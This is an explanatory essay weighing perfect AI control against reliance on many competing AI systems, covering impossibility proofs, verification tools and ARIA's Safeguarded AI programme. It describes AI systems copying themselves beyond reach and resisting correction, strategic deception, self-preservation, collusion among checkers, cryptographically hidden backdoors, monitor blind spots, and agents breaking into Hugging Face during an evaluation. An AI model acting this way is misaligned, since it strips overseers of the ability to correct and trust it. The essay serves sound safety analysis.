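# Whether powerful AI can be perfectly controlled, and the case for relying on many competing systems

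## What perfect control means and what competing systems are meant to provide

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about how people can protect themselves from systems that may come to outperform them at most tasks. Some want to control every powerful system so tightly that it cannot do serious harm. Others doubt that anyone can guarantee such control, and would rely on many different systems, run by different people, to limit the damage that any one of them can do. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the university's April announcement of a new paper, presents the second approach. According to the announcement, perfect alignment of AI with human wishes is mathematically impossible, so developers should build a varied "ecosystem" of systems with different goals and values, which can counterbalance any one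 of them that turns harmful.

The headline contrasts diversity with control, but the impossibility claim below it is about alignment. Control and alignment are different, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

Whether AI can be perfectly controlled has become a practical question because AI systems called *agents* now take actions in pursuit of a task, rather than only answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that releases of agents sped up sharply in 2025, that agents became more autonomous over the same period, and that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. It also reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical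 software by over 1000%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

### Control and alignment in a payments office

Suppose a wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its bank account to pay suppliers. The company forbids payments to anyone not on an approved list, and payments above €10,000 without a manager's signature.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match what specified people intend or value. *Control* concerns what those people can bring about. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control as a relation between any two systems, in which A controls B if A can influence B so as to reach the states of the world that A desires. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it from the person's side, as the ability to set attainable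 goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The wholesaler's manager may have a stop button and still lack control. If the agent pays four hundred invoices an hour and the manager reads the ledger once a day, thousands of payments could go out before the manager sees a reason to press it.

Now suppose the developer trained the agent on a score that counted closed invoices, and the agent has become misaligned and pays anything that looks payable. If the bank's software refuses every payment that breaks the company's two rules, the company still has a fair amount of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety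 measures may contain a misaligned system. They caution that researchers disagree about whether any measures could contain a highly capable one. Only perfect alignment is sufficient, because an agent that shares its owner's aims on almost every day of the year may still be beyond the owner's control on the day it doesn't.

Whether an AI is under control also depends on whose control is meant. If the manager orders a payment to a sanctioned country and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to, the developer, rather than the manager, has controlled the agent's action. Control can also differ by level, since the manager can lose control of one payment and still control the year's budget.

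*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how literally the agent takes its orders. Suppose a manager tells the agent to pay everything due on Friday. Under explicit control, the agent pays a duplicate invoice because the duplicate is due. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and skips the duplicate. Under aligned control, it also infers that the manager would not want to pay for goods that arrived broken. Under delegated control, it works out for itself what is best for the company in the long run, which may mean paying nobody. More interpretation prevents some stupid errors but makes the agent harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy.

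*Perfect control* is a guarantee that a system will not, in any situation, do something its overseers have ruled out. *Bounded control* is a guarantee that holds with a stated probability or under stated conditions. For example, an agent might make at most one forbidden payment in a million, provided that the approved list is accurate and the bank's own check is running. Perfect control exists for small systems, such as Yampolskiy's example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, whose source code a person can verify in full. An agent that reads emails from strangers is much harder to control perfectly, because nobody can list the situations it will meet.

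A philosopher writing in the magazine Persuasion argues that training cannot close that gap because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules. A payments agent penalised a thousand times for paying forged invoices may learn never to pay them, or it may learn never to pay the ones that auditors look at, and its record up to that point would be the same. This argument against a guarantee seems right and hard to answer. The essay also claims that alignment is impossible, which does not follow. People generalise from finite experience about employees and bridges all the time, without guarantees, and are usually right. Today's control is bounded at best. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. People still disagree about whether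 bounded control is good enough and what should back it up when it fails.

### Four kinds of competition

Having many systems can help in more than one way. *Redundancy* means having several systems for one job, so the job can still get done if one fails. *Diversity* means differences in design, training, aims or owner that make systems fail in different ways. *Resilience* is the ability of a society or network to absorb a failure and recover from it. The wholesaler gets redundancy from a second agent that reads every invoice, diversity if that agent has different weaknesses, and resilience from its insurance and cash reserve. The amount of each that competition provides depends on who or what is competing.

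Several copies of one model provide redundancy but almost no diversity. They help when a server crashes, or when one run makes a chance error that another run avoids. But a forged invoice that fools one copy will very likely fool the rest, and if training has given the model a bad goal, every copy has that goal.

A developer with several models can use the differences between them to catch some errors peculiar to one model, either by training a small model to watch a large one or by giving two generations the same task. This arrangement cannot check the developer itself. One management decides what all the models do, and a thief who gets inside the company may reach every model it has. Casper and Mindermann also note that when AI does the overseeing, the human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

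Systems from rival makers have separate owners. The wholesaler can hire a second company's agent to audit the first company's agent, and drop whichever does worse. The second company profits from finding faults in the first company's agent, and no single board can order both companies to ignore them. This is a check on a maker's negligence or dishonesty, but it is weaker if the makers trained their systems on the same data, or if each of them skimps on testing to release first.

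Rival states provide a check on whoever controls the AI companies. If a government takes over all of its country's AI companies, competition among them no longer limits its power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how a world of many states limits the damage a bad one can do: other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies give the rest a model for reform. Most of these remedies are slow, and invasion means war. They also don't address problems such as forged invoices. Evidence that two models catch each other's errors is not evidence that two governments will restrain each other, but writers on both sides too readily infer one from the other.

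In the same paper, Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses the term *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which has no outside check and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In a *multipolar world*, several powerful AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. The number of systems isn't enough to distinguish the two, because, as Bostrom notes, a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. A single ruler might run a million different models that check each other's work, and still face no outside check. Which arrangement would be better in the long run is a separate and much disputed question.

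### The case for control

Engineers usually learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next design is safer. Advocates of strict control fear that the failure of a very powerful AI system would leave nobody able to investigate. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme that grades losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. A large payment to a fraudster is severe for the wholesaler but not necessarily persistent, because the bank may get the money back. "Strict" loss of control is high on both scales, for example when a system copies itself beyond its owner's reach and resists correction.

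Yampolskiy argues that people may get many attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the worst, and that where the stakes are existential "there is no such thing as partial safety". In his view, adding more AI systems makes the problem harder, and if nobody can make one superintelligence safe, there is no need to analyse a world that contains several. Each extra system is another that can go wrong or that someone can steal or misuse. Some would also be impossible to recall, because anyone may download, run and alter an *open-weight model*. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones and that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

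Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Many of the tests took place in artificial settings, and the systems were those available up to mid-2025. The review therefore falls well short of establishing the danger, but it doesn't justify dismissing it.

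### The case for plurality

If control succeeds completely, the system does only what its controller permits, so everything depends on the controller. A perfectly obedient system would serve a thief, a faction within the company or a government that sends soldiers to the data centre as readily as it served the people who built it. Better control therefore makes the system more valuable to anyone who might seize it. Even an honest controller may rule out the wrong things and find out too late. Rivals with systems of comparable strength can still resist a controller who misuses the system or makes such a mistake. Without them nobody can, and in Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket."

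Chin and colleagues also give the plural side some support, perhaps unintentionally. They define people as being in control when they can reliably get what they care about, such as food and shelter. Humanity might keep that ability without directly controlling every AI system, just as townspeople don't need to control each shop if they can buy bread from another.

If AI systems fail independently, adding more of them makes it more likely that at least one will fail but less likely that all will. Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, while the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. With a single system, both figures are 1%. Yampolskiy's worry that more systems mean more failures is therefore correct, and if one failure is enough to ruin everything, ten systems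 are nearly ten times as dangerous as one. But ten are far safer than one if the nine sound systems can contain the failed one, which requires them to be strong and quick enough as well as sound.

The tiny figure also depends on the systems failing independently. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, an early version of the King's College paper, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) claim that the probability of all agents turning harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that designers give them "orthogonal objectives" (unrelated ones). If all ten systems share one hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of making them fail, the chance that all ten fail rises back to about 1%.

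### Combining the two

The approaches can be combined. The wholesaler can cap what its agent may spend, have a rival maker's agent audit the payments, and insure itself against what both miss. Casper and Mindermann recommend much the same for society at large. They place control within a series of defences, and they now treat societal resilience as a separate line of work beside it because growing misuse and malfunction have shown that prevention alone is insufficient. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), the published paper behind the King's College announcement, keeps a place for "some degree of soft controllability" and warns that uncontrolled divergence carries its own risks. Relying on competing systems also requires some control, since a rival's system is a useful check only if the rival can direct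 it.

The approaches still compete for money and for law, and they rest on different assumptions. Proofs, experiments and the attack on Hugging Face now bear on several of these. Anyone who relies mainly on control needs the following to be true:

- Overseers can put a trustworthy limit on the chance of failure of a system more capable than themselves, and the limit survives as the system improves.
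- That limit is low enough for harm that nobody can reverse.
- Everyone able to build such a system accepts the same discipline, including states that distrust each other.
- Whoever holds the controls stays honest and answerable to others.

Reliance on many systems needs different things:

- The systems fail for different reasons and at different times.
- They do not collude, meaning that systems whose job is to check one another do not cooperate against the people they serve.
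- No system or owner gets so far ahead that the rest cease to matter.
- Defending against a dangerous system costs little enough, compared with attacking, that the others can afford it.
- Failures unfold slowly enough for somebody to respond.

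## The proofs that perfect control is impossible

To guarantee that the wholesaler's agent will never pay a forged invoice, someone would have to establish, before the agent runs, how it will respond to every email it could receive. Several researchers claim to have proved that nobody can do this for AI systems in general. Many of their proofs build on a 1936 result about whether computer programs finish.

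### The halting problem

A program either finishes, which computer scientists call *halting*, or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while one that starts at one and keeps adding one until the total is negative runs forever. These two cases are easy to settle by reading the code, but longer programs are harder, and running them doesn't always help, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might stop tomorrow. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines, in a finite time, whether the program will halt.

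Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. If a perfect halting-checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a short program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary halts. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker can't be perfect.

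A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every instance. Researchers usually prove that a question is undecidable by *reduction*, which means showing that anyone who could always answer it could also solve the halting problem. Turing's proof concerns an idealised computer, the *Turing machine*, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and so never runs out of memory. It can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A system that can do everything a Turing machine can is *Turing-complete*.

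### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) divides containment into two tasks. The first is deciding whether a program, given a certain input, will harm people, and the second is blocking the program if it will and letting it run if it won't. The paper proves that no procedure can do the first task for every program.

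Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes in any other program, T, and an input for it. HaltHarm runs T on that input and, if T halts, carries out some harmful act. T itself cannot hurt anyone, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts.

Suppose somebody has a perfect harm-checker and gives it HaltHarm along with T and T's input. The answer "harmful" would mean that T halts, and "harmless" would mean that it doesn't. The harm-checker would then solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker. Running HaltHarm in a sealed test environment doesn't get around this, because the tester would wait forever exactly when the right answer is "harmless".

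A fraudster could create the same problem with the payments agent by emailing it a long calculation and asking it to pay a forged invoice once the calculation ends. If the agent would obey, predicting whether it will pay requires predicting whether the calculation ends.

To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, that its input (the state of the world) could contain any program, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it. But the proof works only if the machine behaves like HaltHarm, running the calculation and then doing the harm. A machine that can run any program need not act on the result. For example, an agent that ignores instructions from strangers would not make the payment, whatever the result.

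*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, generalizes the result. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Obeying the wholesaler's payment rules is one such property. Alfonseca and colleagues add that superintelligence is another, so people may not even be able to tell when it has arrived.

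### The King's College proof

In the supplement to the King's College paper, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use a reduction to study whether an AI agent's outputs settle as it keeps learning. The agent *converges* if its output for every input approaches a stable answer, and *diverges* if its output for at least some inputs never stabilises. They describe an agent that simulates a Turing machine as part of its internal processing. If the simulated machine halts, the agent gives a constant output from then on. If it doesn't, the agent's outputs keep oscillating. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent will converge could therefore solve the halting problem.

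This works for an agent with unlimited memory, but an agent can settle down without being aligned. It might settle on paying every invoice it receives, including forged ones, while a harmless agent might never settle because it keeps rewording its polite refusals. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is closer to what the King's College paper needs because it concerns harm directly. The supplement also extends the result to "any LLM AI agent" (an agent built on a large language model). If that means each individual agent, the construction doesn't support the claim. It shows that no single method works for all agents, including some built around a simulated Turing machine. A method might still exist for a particular agent, such as the one in the payments office.

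The same supplement contains a second, looser argument. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list, and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general AI will run into such statements, fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, and so become unpredictable. They also argue that any constraints people add will belong to a larger system that has unprovable truths too. Simpler systems, such as those limited to arithmetic without multiplication, are predictable but in their view too weak for general intelligence.

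Gödel's theorem limits what people or machines can prove from a set of axioms, but it doesn't imply that a machine's actions are unpredictable. The payments agent could search for a proof for an hour, fail to find one and hold back the payment, and its manager could have predicted all of this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) correctly draws a narrower conclusion from the theorem, that a checker relying on one set of axioms will either fail to approve some safe systems or approve some unsafe ones.

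### Proofs about smaller machines

No real computer has an endless tape. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that language models in use today are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision, and claims undecidability only for Turing-complete architectures. The proofs that AI models can be Turing-complete rely on idealisations. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved this for the transformer, the design behind most language models, but used a simplified version of the mechanism that picks out relevant text and left finite precision for later work.

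But even a small system can fall under these theorems. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes a network only four units wide that can simulate any Turing machine if its output is repeatedly fed back in. The network keeps the machine's state in the digits of the numbers that pass through it, so the simulation needs numbers with unlimited digits, which ordinary hardware can't store.

For ordinary networks, the obstacle is time. Agarwal showed that it is *NP-hard* to check whether feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, are aligned over all inputs. No known method always solves NP-hard problems in a manageable time as they grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in earlier proofs of the underlying result but no reason to doubt it, and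 showed that it holds even for networks with a single layer.

Agarwal argues that a checker can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three: soundness (it never approves a bad system), completeness (it never rejects a good one) and tractability (it finishes in reasonable time). One reason is NP-hardness, and the other is that a quick checker can try only finitely many inputs. For example, a system might read a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number is above a fixed threshold, and count as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a checker that tries no input in that gap cannot tell the good system from the bad one. For any sound checker that tries *n* inputs, there is a boundary between good and bad that makes it wrongly reject a band of good systems at least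 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, which is 5% of the range when *n* is nine.

This second argument assumes that the checker only watches outputs. Anyone who could open the system and read its threshold would know the answer. Agarwal's opening example is a sorting program that people trust because they have proved that it sorts every list, including lists nobody has tried. Reading the billions of numbers inside a language model is vastly harder, but that difficulty is a different obstacle from the finite number of tests.

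Agarwal also tried a proof tool on a tiny network with 32 hidden units. The network's output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 across a square region of inputs. The tool could certify sub-regions covering up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output stayed above 0.0002. The network had 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so some of the shortfall may come from the network's real errors as well as the tool's conservative estimates.

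*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a related result by turning a logical formula into a decision rule for an AI. The rule is safe if the formula is true for every combination of true and false values of its variables, and unsafe otherwise. A single combination that makes the formula false proves the rule unsafe, but proving it safe may require checking all 2^*m* combinations of *m* variables. Deciding whether such a rule is safe is *coNP-complete*. Yao assumes that the AI can represent any true-or-false function of *m* variables, and that "safe" means safe for every combination of their values.

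Yao also argues that the same barrier makes realistic targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion decisions, intractable for any sufficiently complex system. Even that target isn't especially strict for a busy system, since an agent making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. But Yao's theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, which is one in 2^*m* for *m* yes-or-no inputs. One in a billion is below that rate only if there are 29 inputs or fewer, and a computer can then simply try every combination, since there are at most about 540 million. The theorem doesn't apply to this target for systems with more inputs, and with 100 inputs the target is far too loose. About three billion random tests without a failure would support the one-in-a-billion limit with 95% confidence, provided that the tests resemble the situations the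 system will face. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible, and it would provide the kind of guarantee that bounded control needs.

### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on much more than computability in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done so for the control of advanced AI. He then considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI.

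He argues partly from a dilemma. People are a danger to themselves and others, so an AI that obeys them may do terrible things, but if they hand the decisions to the AI, they are no longer in control. In his words, "neither option provides control and safety." He also reproduces an argument that proving one advanced program safe would not make the world as a whole safe. Somebody could remove the program's safeguards and distribute an altered copy that could not be recalled, or independently build another program without safeguards.

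The lack of a proof that control is possible leaves the question open. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. The dilemma works only if control requires good orders as well as obedience, since a dictator with an obedient AI has not lost control of it. The argument about altered copies seems the strongest of the three, because proving one system safe doesn't make the world safe. Its force depends on who can obtain such programs and the hardware to run them, which is not a mathematical question.

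### What the theorems leave open

Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. A question about one program and one input has a definite answer, and people often find it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that particular cases can also be hard, even for tiny machines. Their example is the search for *busy beavers*, the machines that, for a given number of internal states, write the most symbols on a blank tape before they halt. The five-state record-holder runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, people still believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024. Turing's theorem allows people to settle such cases by finding different arguments for different machines.

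A real computer also has finite memory, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, and an observer who waited long enough could tell which. But the wait could be impractically long, because even a small memory has an enormous number of possible states. By Yao's figures, 266 bits, about enough for 33 letters of text, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a checker could in principle verify any one finite machine, but no procedure can certify a safety property across all finite machines, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

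People rarely need to try every case, though. A programmer can prove that the bank's software blocks every unsigned payment above €10,000 without testing every amount, just as a mathematician can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

Builders can also use a checker that stops after a fixed time and reports "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and refuse to run anything that it has not found safe. Turing's and Rice's work doesn't rule out such a checker, which doesn't need to settle every case. If a system rewrites itself, its builders can pause it after each change until they have checked the new version, an option that Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. These precautions cause delays and mean that builders never use some good systems.

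Systems restricted enough to be proved safe may be too limited to be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that proof methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This is a judgement about what useful systems require, not part of their theorem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) is more hopeful, and proposes that developers build systems only from parts they have proved safe, using operations that keep them safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several of the impossibility proofs to support his pessimism, but concedes that they are worst-case results, which don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

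Being unable to predict something is also different from being unable to control it. There is no general way to tell whether a program will stop, but anyone who can reach the power supply can stop it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse precisely but can't prevent it. Alfonseca and colleagues make control depend on prediction by defining containment as a strategy that must both block harmful programs and let all harmless ones run. A company willing to block some harmless payments needs much less foresight. It still needs some, because the bank can check an amount but may be unable to check whether the goods on an invoice exist.

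### When worst cases matter

Yao argues that the worst case matters more for advanced AI than for ordinary software. Programmers use methods that are very slow in the worst case because it rarely comes up, but a capable system with the wrong goal would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and so would a human attacker. If one email in a billion makes the payments agent pay a forged invoice, the flaw hardly matters while emails arrive more or less at random, but a fraudster who finds that email can send it every morning.

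A low error rate can leave many such inputs for an attacker to find. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that even when the proportion of errors is limited, the number of failures can grow exponentially with the size of the input. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, an error rate of one in a billion leaves more than a billion trillion combinations on which the system fails. They also show that ruling out all errors by example can be impractical, because one extra gate in a simple circuit can make the number of examples needed grow exponentially.

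If checking a network is hard because failures are hard to find, an attacker may struggle to find one too, which is a difficulty for Yao's reply. The attacker still has the easier job, since an attack needs only one failure while the checker must rule out all of them. The attacker's advantage is greater if they planted the flaw themselves. Yao describes a system whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. The builder knows the key, but an inspector would have to break the encryption. Großmann reports a similar result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

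The gap also widens if the AI is better at searching than the people and tools that check it. Advocates of strict control worry about this situation most, and random testing is a poor guide to it. A limit based on random tests is good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about sabotage, whether by a person or by the system itself. Nayebi (2026) concludes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that overseers should concentrate on the parts of a system's work where safety is most at stake instead of covering everything evenly, because finite samples miss rare and harmful situations.

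### Whether competing systems escape the proofs

One computer can run several programs by switching between them, so a group of interacting programs is mathematically one larger program. Rice's theorem therefore applies to groups as well, which means no procedure can decide, for every possible group of AI systems, whether its members will keep one another in check.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept something very close to this, writing that steering an AI's behaviour is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason" as predicting it. Taken literally, this undermines their own proposal, which relies on people and friendlier agents influencing the rest. If undecidability makes a single agent uncontrollable, it also makes an ecosystem of agents unsteerable. If it only rules out a method that works in every case, steering may often succeed, but so may ordinary control. They also concede,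 in the early version of the paper, that arguments from computability cannot prove that diversity slows any convergence among the agents.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that supervise one another. A supervisor much simpler than the system it watches will have blind spots, so some change to that system will go undetected. A supervisor general enough to have no blind spots is as hard to certify as the system it watches. Adding a third system to watch the supervisor repeats the problem, so the last supervisor is uncertified no matter how many are added.

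Having more agents can also make alignment harder. Nayebi identifies the number of agents as one of three basic barriers, alongside the number of tasks and the number of possible situations. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still produce harmful results together, through competition and feedback.

A second system can still help. If a rival maker's agent catches nine in ten of the forged invoices that the first agent would have paid, the wholesaler is better off, even though nobody can certify either agent. But that rate has to be measured, because the proofs don't provide one for a single system or for many. It may also be much lower for the forgeries that were hardest for the first agent to spot.

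## Guaranteed Safe AI: proving a particular system safe

The undecidability theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but an engineer can still choose one program and try to prove something about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this for AI systems that could cause serious harm. Before releasing such a system, its developer would have to show that the chance of harm is below a limit set by society, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has backed the idea with £59 million.

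Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers learned some of that theory from bridges that had collapsed.

### A battery beside a power line

The guarantee needs three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, provided the world model is right.

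Suppose a grid operator wants a small neural network to run a large battery in a town at the end of a power line. The line can carry 100 megawatts (MW) without overheating. When the town needs more than that, the battery has to supply the difference, and it can supply up to 30 MW.

The world model here is mostly subtraction, since the line carries the town's demand minus the battery's output. The operator also assumes that demand stays between 60 and 125 MW and that the battery delivers within 1 MW of what the network orders. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of things they might do and requiring the proof to hold for every action in the set, so the operator needs only a range of demand, not a prediction of when people will use electricity.

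The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 MW. It is easy to write because it concerns one measurable quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none at all to an account of everything people might want in every context. They place a hand-written rule about a limited property a little below the middle.

The verifier has to cover every demand between 60 and 125 MW, including fractional values such as 93.7182 MW. If *d* is the demand and *u* is the output that the network orders, the spare capacity on the line is *m* = 100 − (*d* − *u*). A tool such as α,β-CROWN takes the whole range of *d* at once and calculates, layer by layer, limits that the network's signals cannot exceed. If the final limits are too loose to be useful, it splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*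 (2026) is a tutorial on applying this tool to controllers, including those for power systems.

If the tool shows that *m* is always at least 1 MW, the line is safe even if the battery delivers 1 MW too little. If it can show only that *m* is at least −2 MW, the operator can't tell whether the neural network is faulty or the calculation is too cautious. The result still shows that the overload can't exceed 3 MW, including the battery's error. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies such worst-case limits to neural networks that choose settings for a whole grid. Exact methods are typically practical only for moderately sized networks with linear constraints, according to the paper, but the physics of a real grid isn't linear.

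A grid also has to remain stable from one moment to the next. Engineers can sometimes prove this with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that it may not be possible to prove stability directly for a neural network running a power grid. She suggests training another network to find a suitable function, because checking one is far easier than finding it. Nobody then has to trust the AI that found the function. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a trustworthy proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

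The operator would also use a *runtime monitor* to watch the controller at work. If demand reaches 130 MW, the assumptions behind the proof no longer hold, and the monitor can hand over to a simpler backup controller that asks factories to use less power. Switching the main controller off without a backup could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which a learned program makes broad choices and a separate safety layer, or *shield*, enforces limits on individual actions.

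### What engineers have verified so far

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its first plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would produce systems with safety guarantees for jobs such as running energy networks and clinical trials. According to Ammann, the larger aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

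One of the nine teams working on applications took on a problem close to the battery example, but at a national scale. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the team's project, SAGEflex, which is meant to let AI agents coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Small changes in how people use these devices could free up as much energy as several big power plants, but grid operators have not adopted this kind of coordination because it lacks safety guarantees.

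ARIA then changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities he wanted, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Later ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though the first-round projects will finish as scheduled. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says it did this because progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Eight new projects on cybersecurity now share £22 million. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on societal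 resilience instead. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

This shift is a problem for anyone who relies mainly on control, though it is not evidence against the mathematics. The case for control requires universal adoption, among other things, and the people running one of the best-funded attempts at provable safety no longer expect that to happen in time.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has so far produced more theory and tools than verified systems. ARIA lists 22 funded projects on theory alone. It also highlights one applied team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The programme page lists no finished AI controller with a proof of safety.

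The best results are for ordinary software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, which produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. The problem was the amount of work required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines.

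AI is reducing the work this takes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but for only 44% and 27% in the other two. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report in Ars Technica, describes a four-week project on the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. DeepMind's AI proved several properties of parts of the protocol and found no new flaws. When the researchers gave it older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and the proofs failed, as they should have. The project didn't cover the whole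 app, people reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made it faster.

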